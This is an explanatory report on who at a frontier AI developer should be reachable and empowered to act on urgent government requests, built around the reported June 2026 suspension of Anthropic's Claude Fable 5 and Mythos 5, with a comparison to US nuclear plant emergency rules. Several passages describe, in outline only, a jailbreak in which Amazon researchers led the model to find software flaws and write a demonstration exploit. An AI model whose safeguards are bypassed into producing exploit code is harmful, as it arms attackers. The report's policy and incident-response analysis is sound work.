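# Standing channels and delegated authority for urgent government requests to frontier AI developers

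## What an urgent government request asks of an AI developer

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of their customers never hold a copy of the model. They use a hosted model, which the company runs on servers and people reach through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the model). Whoever hosts a model can change it, limit it or switch it off.

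Governments now ask developers to use that power, sometimes with only hours' notice. Who should answer such a request, and with what authority, became a practical question on 12 June 2026. That day, Anthropic received a US government order and complied by switching off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. It announced the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

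### Three kinds of urgent contact

Sometimes the company has to contact the government first, because it has found something on its own systems, such as a user who seems to be planning violence or a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. After human reviewers looked at it, the company closed the account but didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. The account belonged to the perpetrator of the later shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister and said that under its newer criteria the company would refer the same account to the police. The original decision depended on the company's own threshold and the people who applied it. According to *Closing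 the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law-journal article, OpenAI's silence violated no Canadian law and would have violated no American law had the events happened in the United States.

In other cases the government wants an access restriction. It may ask the company to close one person's account, cut off a country, or disable a function such as finding flaws in software, while the model keeps running for everyone else. The hard part is restricting only the intended users, because officials have to describe the target precisely and the company needs a technical way to tell those users from the rest.

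The government may instead want the whole model withdrawn. For a hosted model, this usually means suspension, where the company switches the model off for everyone but can switch it back on later. Anthropic's statement used the word "recalling", and model recall is the broader term for withdrawing a released model from its users.

A restriction can become a withdrawal for purely technical reasons. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Whoever handles such a request has to know what the company's systems can separate before agreeing to anything.

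### What a developer can do with a hosted model

A developer has many options between leaving a model fully available and shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI and sorts the possible steps into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. A company can combine them. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a developer reduces the number of requests allowed per hour for everyone except customers on a list drawn up in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies.

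The smallest step is often to tighten a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier still reaches only harmless material. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique that had alarmed the government. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

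Tightening a classifier is easy to undo, since the company can loosen it again whenever it likes, but it may be slow to do. Nearly three weeks passed between the order and Fable 5's return, and work on the new classifier took up at least part of that time. Moving the threshold of an existing classifier ought to be much faster than training a new one. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and that the Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes. In that time, a company can probably only take the more drastic step of withdrawing the models.

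A company can close an account quickly, and reopen it just as quickly if it made a mistake. But banned users can sign up again. OpenAI has a system for spotting those who do, yet it found the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's second account only after the perpetrator's name became public, O'Leary wrote.

A developer can restrict a region by refusing connections from internet addresses there, or by refusing customers who pay from there. This is also easy to apply and lift, but an internet address shows only roughly where a device is, can be disguised, and doesn't show the user's citizenship. A regional block would therefore not have met an order that covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

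Suspension stops all use but leaves the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on the host's servers, so turning the model back on is technically simple. The US government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records the model working again on Amazon's cloud on 1 July. A host can also restore a model in stages. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June.

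The harm to customers in the meantime is harder to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break applications other companies have built on a model, which in some industries could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, too soon for much to depend on either. Fable 5 was also only three days old when Anthropic suspended it, but the company said it reached hundreds of millions of people. A model's age may be a poor measure of how much people depend on it when it goes straight into products they already use.

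Decommissioning goes further than suspension because the company destroys the model and its data. This is irreversible, and it is hard to think of an urgent request that would need it, since suspension also stops all use of the hosted model.

### Downloaded copies and cloud resellers

Everything above assumes that the developer, or a partner it can reach, runs the model. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer without any contact with the developer. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people install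 it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do (monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, discontinue the model) and points out that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. If a government calls at night about a downloadable model, the person who answers can stop further downloads from the company's own pages and ask other sites to remove their copies. Beyond that, the person can help by telling officials plainly that the developer cannot control existing copies, so that the officials can concentrate on other defences.

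Hosted models have a milder form of the same problem, because cloud companies often host them too and resell access. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, put Fable 5 on sale through two services, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). The two look alike to a customer but differ in who can shut off access. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates the system behind that service, whereas AWS operates the one behind Bedrock.

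When Anthropic suspended its models in June, it had to ask AWS, a reseller, to cut off access. AWS told customers in a notice, preserved by the outage tracker IsDown in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered Fable 5. Each reseller needs someone available at all hours who can act on such a request, and a suspension is complete only when all of them have finished. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers get their partners, including computing providers, to adopt the same response procedures in advance, and that developers write the possibility of sudden restrictions into customers' contracts.

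### Requests and orders

A company can lawfully refuse a government request, but refusing an order carries a legal penalty. The technical steps may be the same in both cases. With a request, though, the company has to judge whether the danger is real and the remedy proportionate, while with an order it mainly has to work out what compliance involves and whether to object afterwards. The laws that allow a government to order a model off the market vary by country.

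Under its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) discloses data in the United States when it receives a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent, and it requires a warrant for what users have written. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, it decides case by case whether to disclose data without any of these. The official must give a name and contact details, describe the emergency, and explain why there is no time to get legal process and how the data would help. Demands to remove or restrict content must come in writing from an official government email address and state the legal basis. OpenAI then decides whether and how far to comply.

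These rules are sensible for checking whether a caller is genuine and what power the caller has. But they cover data and content, and include no procedure for a demand to withdraw a model.

Officials can also pressure a company without ordering anything, which American lawyers call jawboning. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, writes that people have always thought much informal pressure of this kind entirely constitutional. It becomes a constitutional problem when persuasion turns into coercion. A Congressional Research Service note discusses this boundary in connection with the 2024 Supreme Court case *NRA v. Vullo*. Relevant factors include whether the listener took the official's words as a threat and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. These cases are about speech, and it is unclear how much they would help a company under pressure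 to switch off a model.

A request can also become a demand. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull its latest model, failed, and sent a letter the same evening. A company that treats the first call as optional may have very little time to act when the second message comes.

### Being reachable and having authority

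After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers asked OpenAI for a direct line to the police. O'Leary's letter promised direct points of contact, and BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that chief executive Sam Altman agreed to one with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. These contacts make the company reachable, but the letter gives them no power to make decisions. Their job is to pass information on quickly once OpenAI has decided to make a referral.

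After the shutdown, Anthropic said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and create a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It did not say what that team may do overnight without first contacting anyone else.

Such a team would need delegated authority, meaning written power for a named person below the chief executive to make specified decisions without asking first. The opposite is undelegated leadership, in which only the top executive or headquarters can make an urgent decision and everyone else passes messages upwards. A company can have an excellent telephone line and still lack delegated authority.

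People who write about AI incidents mostly agree that responsibility should be settled early, but they agree less on who should hold it. O'Brien and colleagues list decision-making authority among the things to establish before an incident. Yet in both of their worked scenarios, the security team escalates to the chief information security officer and arranges an emergency meeting before the company restricts the model for its users generally. That is reasonable when the company has a day to respond, but with a 90-minute deadline the meeting could use up most of the time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for playbooks that cover when to revoke API access or restore an earlier version of a model, and for exercises to test them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would assign responsibility beforehand to working groups for each type of threat, but those groups would be independent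 of the developers, so someone inside the company would still need permission to act on their decisions.

A serious argument against delegating is that a junior employee who can suspend a model might do so by mistake, or be persuaded to by a stranger on the telephone, and the suspension might affect hundreds of millions of people. The argument is weaker for closing an account than for switching off a model, so whether to delegate may depend on the step.

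Other industries have had to strike this balance, and three questions make their arrangements comparable.

1. Who can be reached? A standing channel is a contact route between company and government that both sides agree in advance, staff at all hours and test. The duty officer is the person on shift who answers it. An alternate is a named substitute with the same authority, for when the duty officer is ill, asleep or on an aeroplane.
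2. What may that person decide alone? The answer has to name decisions, such as closing an account or suspending a model, because "handling" an incident can mean anything from taking a note to cutting off every customer.
3. By when? The response clock is the time allowed between a defined starting event and a required notice or action, and the choice of starting event can matter as much as the number of minutes. For the most severe jailbreaks Anthropic has promised to start on countermeasures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". That clock does not start when the telephone rings. It starts when somebody at the company has confirmed that the problem is severe, and a government with a 90-minute deadline in mind may be counting from the call.

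## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, mainly against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Mythos models to find and fix software flaws. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that the US administration and Britain's AI Security Institute had both reviewed Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

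### From the jailbreak report to the shutdown

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, their prompts led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

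On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. In Politico's slightly different account, Amazon was responding to a request from the administration for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

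On Friday morning, Bessent met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others to decide what to do. A White House official told Politico that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and felt it had "proof". After the meeting, officials tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

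They first asked for him at around noon Eastern Time, a person close to Anthropic told Politico, and he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but did not say what the threat was.

Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that would remove all the model's protections. The officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the flaw. He asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. According to Politico, Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision".

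Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

If the 90 minutes began at 1 p.m., they ended at 2:30, almost three hours before the government sent the order. The calls with Amodei probably account for much of that gap. Anthropic switched the models off less than five hours after the order arrived.

### Where the accounts conflict

Nearly everything public about the calls comes from anonymous people with a reason to blame the other side. Officials gave their version to Politico, Axios and Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). One person, President Trump's technology adviser David Sacks, posted an account on X under his own name. *How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) presents it alongside Anthropic's.

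| Point in dispute | US officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact on 12 June | Officials talked to the company for hours from early Friday (Axios) | Officials asked for Amodei at about noon (Politico); the call with the deadline came at 1 p.m. (Axios) |
| Reaching the leadership | The company told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat (Politico, Fox Business) | The retreat claim is "absolutely false" (Politico); executives were in touch within 15 minutes (Fox Business) and Amodei within 75 (Politico) |
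| What the government wanted | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Nolan); officials begged for hours (Politico) | Take the models down in 90 minutes, with no details and no begging (Politico) |
| What Anthropic answered | Amodei refused (Nolan) | The company never refused to fix anything (Fox Business) |

Some of these claims are consistent with each other. Officials could have asked for Amodei at noon, spoken to other executives by 12:15, announced the deadline at 1 p.m. and had Amodei on the line at 1:15. The claim that talks began early on Friday is harder to reconcile with the others, because officials told Politico that they held their own meeting that morning and tried to reach Amodei afterwards. They may well have spent hours trying to persuade him, but probably in the afternoon.

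Neither side has published anything that settles the question of the retreat, but both agree that Amodei wasn't immediately available. The person close to Anthropic said he was "out of pocket" (unreachable) and that the company offered other senior leaders in his place.

That offer is the day's most interesting detail on the question of delegated authority, and the least documented. The public record doesn't show who these leaders were, or whether any of them could have pulled the model without asking Amodei. They may only have been able to pass on a message. Amodei handled the later calls himself, which suggests that both sides saw the decision as his. But this is weak evidence, because even a company that delegated broad authority would probably have its chief executive speak to the Treasury Secretary.

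### Reach, evidence and severity

Noon in Washington is 9 a.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, and 12 June was a working Friday, so a duty officer on the night shift would have made no difference. An alternate with Amodei's authority might have saved up to 75 minutes.

But the letter came about four hours after Amodei, the most senior person at the company, joined the calls, so difficulty reaching the company's leadership can't explain most of the failure.

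Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order. In later tests, Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

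Outside specialists came to conclusions similar to those from the company's own tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models don't also present, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

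The officials had reason to worry, since Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous for general release without its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 could pose the kind of national security risk that might prompt a government to intervene in any other technology. Politico reported that White House officials, who had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, were baffled that he wouldn't take the system down over a known weakness.

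Anthropic seems to have had the stronger argument about this jailbreak, but whether it should have suspended the model during the dispute is a separate question. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". If that is true, a voluntary suspension of a day or two might have prevented a shutdown of nearly three weeks. Someone would have needed the authority to order that suspension and a reason to use that authority on evidence they thought weak.

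A pause may not have been enough. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If so, nobody at the company, however senior, could have addressed it.

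Information may also have failed to reach the right people within Anthropic. Amazon had told the company about the jailbreak before Jassy spoke to Bessent, so some of Anthropic's technical staff may have had the relevant report on Friday while officials were telling its executives only about an unspecified threat.

The slow start also did some damage to Anthropic's relations with the administration, which were already strained after a dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. A senior official told Fox Business that the administration's dealings with Anthropic had created a lack of trust. Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026) recounts that in the weeks that followed, anonymous officials repeatedly described Amodei as aloof and unwilling to make himself available. An hour's absence, whatever the reason, made it easy for them to say that the company didn't take the problem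 seriously.

### How a rule about foreign nationals switched off every user

Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter didn't tell Anthropic to shut anything down. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

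Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department can use such a notice to tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export something.

Its reach inside the United States came from the idea of a "deemed export". Under American export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has, in law, exported it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. Showing controlled source code to a visiting French engineer in Boston therefore counts as sending it to France. The rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and they include companies incorporated elsewhere. (Whether a model's answer to a prompt "releases"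 any technology is contested.)

To obey and keep the models running, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship, and in many cases the residence status, of every user. It couldn't, and any answer to an unidentified foreigner could have been an offence, so the only safe course that evening was to shut off the models for everyone. Collecting this information would also have been hard to reconcile with users' privacy, according to Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

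Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order made no exception for Anthropic's own staff. Some of the people the company needed to fix the jailbreak may therefore have lost the right to use the model.

One account suggests that the government intended the shutdown, although the events above make it look like an accident of drafting. A US official told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived*, that Lutnick phoned Amodei on 12 June at Trump's direction to warn him that the letter was coming. After reading it that night, Amodei realised that the models would in effect have to go offline and called back. Lutnick told him that this was the goal. If the official is right, even a perfect nationality check would not have achieved what the government wanted, and Amodei learned this only by phoning Lutnick.

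### Two calmer requests

Earlier in June, the White House had made a much smaller request of Anthropic. Officials had approved the company's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. US officials suspected SK Telecom of ties to China, which it denies.

People familiar with the matter told Wired that the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, that Anthropic complied immediately, and that nobody threatened export controls at the time. The White House disputes the last point, telling Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning of this access. According to SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, White House officials told the Washington Post that Anthropic had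 earlier taken several days to name the added organisations, and that this delay led them to consider controls.

The cutoff of SK Telecom seems to have gone smoothly. The government named one customer, and Anthropic could remove it without affecting anyone else's access. SK Telecom was a significant customer, having invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, but losing it temporarily mattered much less than losing every user of a flagship product. A restriction of this size is the kind a company could most easily delegate to someone below the chief executive. No published account identifies who at Anthropic made the decision or specifies how many hours "immediately" meant.

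On 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. About 20 customers would get it at first, with officials approving each one, according to The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI said this kind of government access process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

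In OpenAI's case, the government asked before the launch, so no customer lost a working product. OpenAI also had time to decide. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick two days before the announcement, as part of what the Associated Press described as a series of negotiations over the preceding weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI held daily technical discussions with the government. Leaving a decision to the chief executive does little harm when the company has days to make it.

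The government's request to OpenAI was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government respond to a refusal with an order. After the Anthropic letter, one person familiar with the events predicted to Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House. OpenAI's compliance is therefore poor evidence that a voluntary system works without the threat of an order.

### Tom Brown and the return of the models

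By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington, and on Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department. According to Herrera and Nolan, two days of talks ended with the controls still in place. A US official told Axios that the company at first wanted to show it had already resolved everything. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replied that its changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. Anthropic says CAISI eventually agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

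During these weeks, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, became the government's main contact at the company. Reports conflict on how far he displaced Amodei. *Anthropic's White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wired report that the White House was now talking to Brown and that the talks had improved since Amodei left them. The Next Web likewise reported that Amodei had taken a hands-off role, which people close to the discussions thought had reduced friction. But a source told Axios that Amodei had never stepped aside for a replacement. In this account, Brown became more involved as the talks became technical, because he could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. He had already spoken to Lutnick and Cairncross several times on the weekend of the shutdown.

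The letters are better evidence than the anonymous quotations. Lutnick addressed the order of 12 June to Amodei, but he wrote to Brown on 26 June to allow Mythos 5 to return to some users, and again on 30 June to end the controls, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So by late June the government was treating Brown as its counterpart, whatever Amodei was doing privately. In September, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) still credited Brown as instrumental in repairing the relationship.

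Brown came close to being an alternate, but only after the models were already off, and it isn't public whether he could commit the company without Amodei's agreement. He seems to have been useful because he had technical knowledge and got on with the officials. A company can look for both qualities when it chooses whom to list.

The letter of 26 June was much narrower than the order it amended. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A developer can enforce a list of approved organisations, unlike a rule about the nationality of anonymous users. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

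In announcing the return, Anthropic made four commitments to the government.

1. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's testers.
2. When it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will quickly investigate them and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently.
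3. It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers.

Alongside the round-the-clock monitoring team, it also promised a shared scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is.

The second commitment comes closest to a standing channel, but it covers messages from Anthropic to the government. On 12 June the urgent message came from the government, and none of the four commitments specifies whom an official should call or gives that person power to suspend a model. The monitoring team will watch for reports like Amazon's, but Anthropic already had that report before the White House acted on it. Receiving it sooner would probably have changed little that day unless the people reading it could also judge its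 severity and tell the government what they had found.

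## US nuclear plants: a licensed decision-maker on every shift

Most American rules on who decides in a nuclear emergency, and how fast, date from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an extract from a presidential commission's report, puts the first pump failure at 36 seconds after 4 a.m. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators didn't understand what was happening, and part of the core melted.

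A supervisor declared an emergency shortly before 7 a.m., after radiation alarms went off. Plant staff then called the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and reached an answering service. The service tried two NRC officials at home, but both had already left for work. The NRC learned of the accident when the office opened at 7:45. According to an NRC chronology, the regional office opened its response centre at 8:00, and a headquarters official ordered the national operations centre activated at 8:05.

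The answering service caused a delay of less than an hour. The longer delay, almost three hours, came before anyone declared an emergency. Until then nobody had a reason to call, so a better telephone line would not have shortened it.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that NRC staff reached the site within hours and stayed in constant touch with the utility, yet the agency took about two days to understand how serious the accident was. On the third day, its senior staff recommended an evacuation based on incomplete and partly wrong information. Communications improved only after Harold Denton, an NRC official, went to the site as the sole source of information, with a White House line to the governor and NRC headquarters.

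### The emergency director

The NRC fixed its own side of the communication channel first. In a 1980 notice, *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, it told plants to use a dedicated telephone line to its operations center, where a duty officer was available 24 hours a day.

The plant's side required more rules, most of them in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2026). Section 50.47, as reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets the standards for emergency plans. A plan must state unambiguously what the people on shift are responsible for, and each main response organisation must have enough staff to keep responding around the clock.

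The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) explain how to meet those standards in their joint guidance, NUREG-0654, which they proposed to revise in *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2015). Under this guidance, every plant always has an emergency director, or emergency coordinator, on shift who can start any emergency action immediately and alone, including advising the state to shelter or evacuate people. At the beginning of an event, this person is usually the shift manager.

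The guidance also limits what the emergency director can delegate. Someone else can dial the telephone, fill in the form or calculate the likely radiation dose. The director must personally decide whether to notify the authorities outside the plant and what protective measures to recommend to them. Plants' own plans commonly require the director to choose the emergency level too. The rule keeps several competent people from each assuming that another has made an urgent decision.

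More senior managers can take over later. The plan must name a line of succession and state the conditions for a handover, so a vice president who telephones the control room doesn't become emergency director just by outranking the person in charge. With a similar arrangement, officials would have known which of the "other senior leaders" Anthropic offered on 12 June could decide.

The shift manager's authority is also backed by a personal qualification. Whenever a reactor is running, someone with a senior operator licence must be in the control room. The NRC issues this licence to the individual after a written examination and an operating test. No government licenses the staff who would answer an urgent call at an AI company, so the company would have to show that its duty officers were competent.

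A shift manager in an emergency is also dealing with a damaged plant. Appendix E to Part 50, which sets out what emergency plans must contain, therefore requires plants to analyse whether on-shift staff have other duties that would stop them from doing their emergency jobs in time.

### Four levels and a 15-minute limit

Plants sort emergencies into four levels. An unusual event means safety at the plant may have declined or there is a security threat, with no release of radioactive material that needs a response outside the plant. An alert involves an actual or potential substantial loss of safety. In a site area emergency, the systems that protect the public have failed or probably will. The highest level, a general emergency, covers actual or imminent severe damage to the core with a possible loss of containment. It also covers attackers taking physical control of the plant.

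The emergency director judges severity using the plant's list of emergency action levels rather than these descriptions alone. Each action level is a condition, such as an instrument reading above a set number, that corresponds to one of the four levels of emergency. Under Appendix E, the plant first agrees the list with state and local authorities and gets the NRC's approval, then reviews it with those authorities every year. The company and the government therefore do most of their arguing about severity before an emergency, whereas Anthropic and the White House had to do it by telephone, under a deadline. It is easier to agree on numerical thresholds for a reactor's coolant pressure than for a jailbreak, though, so the shared severity scale that Anthropic has promised will probably leave more to judgement.

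A plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. The clock starts when operators have indications available that the plant has crossed an emergency action level, even if they haven't confirmed the cause. Anthropic's clock for severe jailbreaks, by contrast, starts only after confirmation. Appendix E forbids plant operators to treat the 15 minutes as a grace period for repairing the fault to avoid a declaration.

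This limit was in guidance for years before a final rule by the NRC (2011) made it binding from 23 December 2011. The rule took effect more than three decades after an accident in which the late declaration did more damage than the unanswered telephone.

Declaring an emergency quickly is tolerable partly because the lower levels have minor consequences. An unusual event requires nothing of the public, and a plant can end it as soon as conditions allow. If an emergency director could only declare nothing or call for an evacuation, they would have good reason to wait.

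### The clocks, and one event worked through

After the plant declares an emergency, it has another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. It then calls the NRC. *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (2026) sets the deadlines for that call and for reporting less serious events.

| Starting event | What the plant must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
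| Indications show that the plant has crossed an emergency action level | Declare an emergency at the right level | 15 minutes |
| Declaration | Notify state and local authorities | 15 minutes |
| Declaration | Notify the NRC, immediately after the state or local authorities | 1 hour |
| Emergency departure from the plant's technical specifications | Notify the NRC | 1 hour |
| A shutdown that the technical specifications require; an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor; a safety matter for which the plant plans a news release | Notify the NRC | 4 hours |
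| Serious degradation of the plant or its safety barriers; taking a contaminated person to hospital; major loss of emergency communications | Notify the NRC | 8 hours |

The last three rows apply only if the plant hasn't already reported the event as an emergency or under a shorter deadline.

Suppose pumps fail at a plant today at 4:00 a.m. and a valve sticks open, much as in 1979. At 4:05 the instruments show a leak large enough to meet the plant's condition for an alert. The shift manager, acting as emergency director, has until 4:20 to declare the alert and does so at 4:15. A communicator in the control room then has until 4:30 to notify the state and the surrounding counties. The communicator reaches them at 4:25 and immediately calls the NRC on the dedicated line. That call must be made by 5:15 at the latest, and the data link that automatically sends plant readings to the NRC must be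 switched on by the same time.

If everyone used all the time allowed, the NRC would hear at 5:20, compared with 7:45 in 1979. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the earlier declaration, since the NRC also heard within an hour of the declaration at Three Mile Island. The example assumes that the shift reads its instruments correctly, which the 1979 operators failed to do. A crew that misreads them will miss the first deadline and count the later ones from too late a time.

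During the event, § 50.72 requires the plant to immediately report any worsening, any change of emergency level, the effect of its protective measures, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks for an open line, someone must stay on it. The duty to report behavior that staff don't understand is unusual. It is valuable because companies are inclined to finish their analysis before telling the government anything, and analysis of a frontier model could take weeks.

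The rule on reporting lost communications is also worth copying. A plant that loses a major part of its ability to call for help must report the loss within eight hours, even if the reactor is running normally.

### Breaking the licence to protect the public

A reactor's licence contains technical specifications, which are detailed limits on how to run the plant. In an accident, following them could make matters worse. Section 50.54(x) therefore lets the licence holder take reasonable action that departs from the licence if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no action within the licence that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent.

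Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before it happens. The NRC explains in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* that this is the lowest-ranking person who can approve it. A senior operator in the control room can therefore approve it without permission from headquarters or the regulator, though the plant must report the departure to the NRC within an hour. At Fukushima in 2011, by contrast, both the company's headquarters and the government intervened in the plant's decisions.

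The power is broad, but an operator can't use it to ignore the licence just to keep electricity flowing or avoid an expensive shutdown. An AI developer could write a similar clause letting its duty officer suspend a model when people are in immediate danger, even if that breaks an internal release plan or a promise of service to customers. Such a clause couldn't exempt the developer from the law, however. Section 50.54(x) can allow departures from the licence because the regulator that wrote the licence also wrote the exception.

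### When the government calls the plant

Most of these rules concern calls from the plant to the government, but warnings about an attack can come from the government. The NRC's operations center may be the first to tell a plant that an aircraft is heading towards it.

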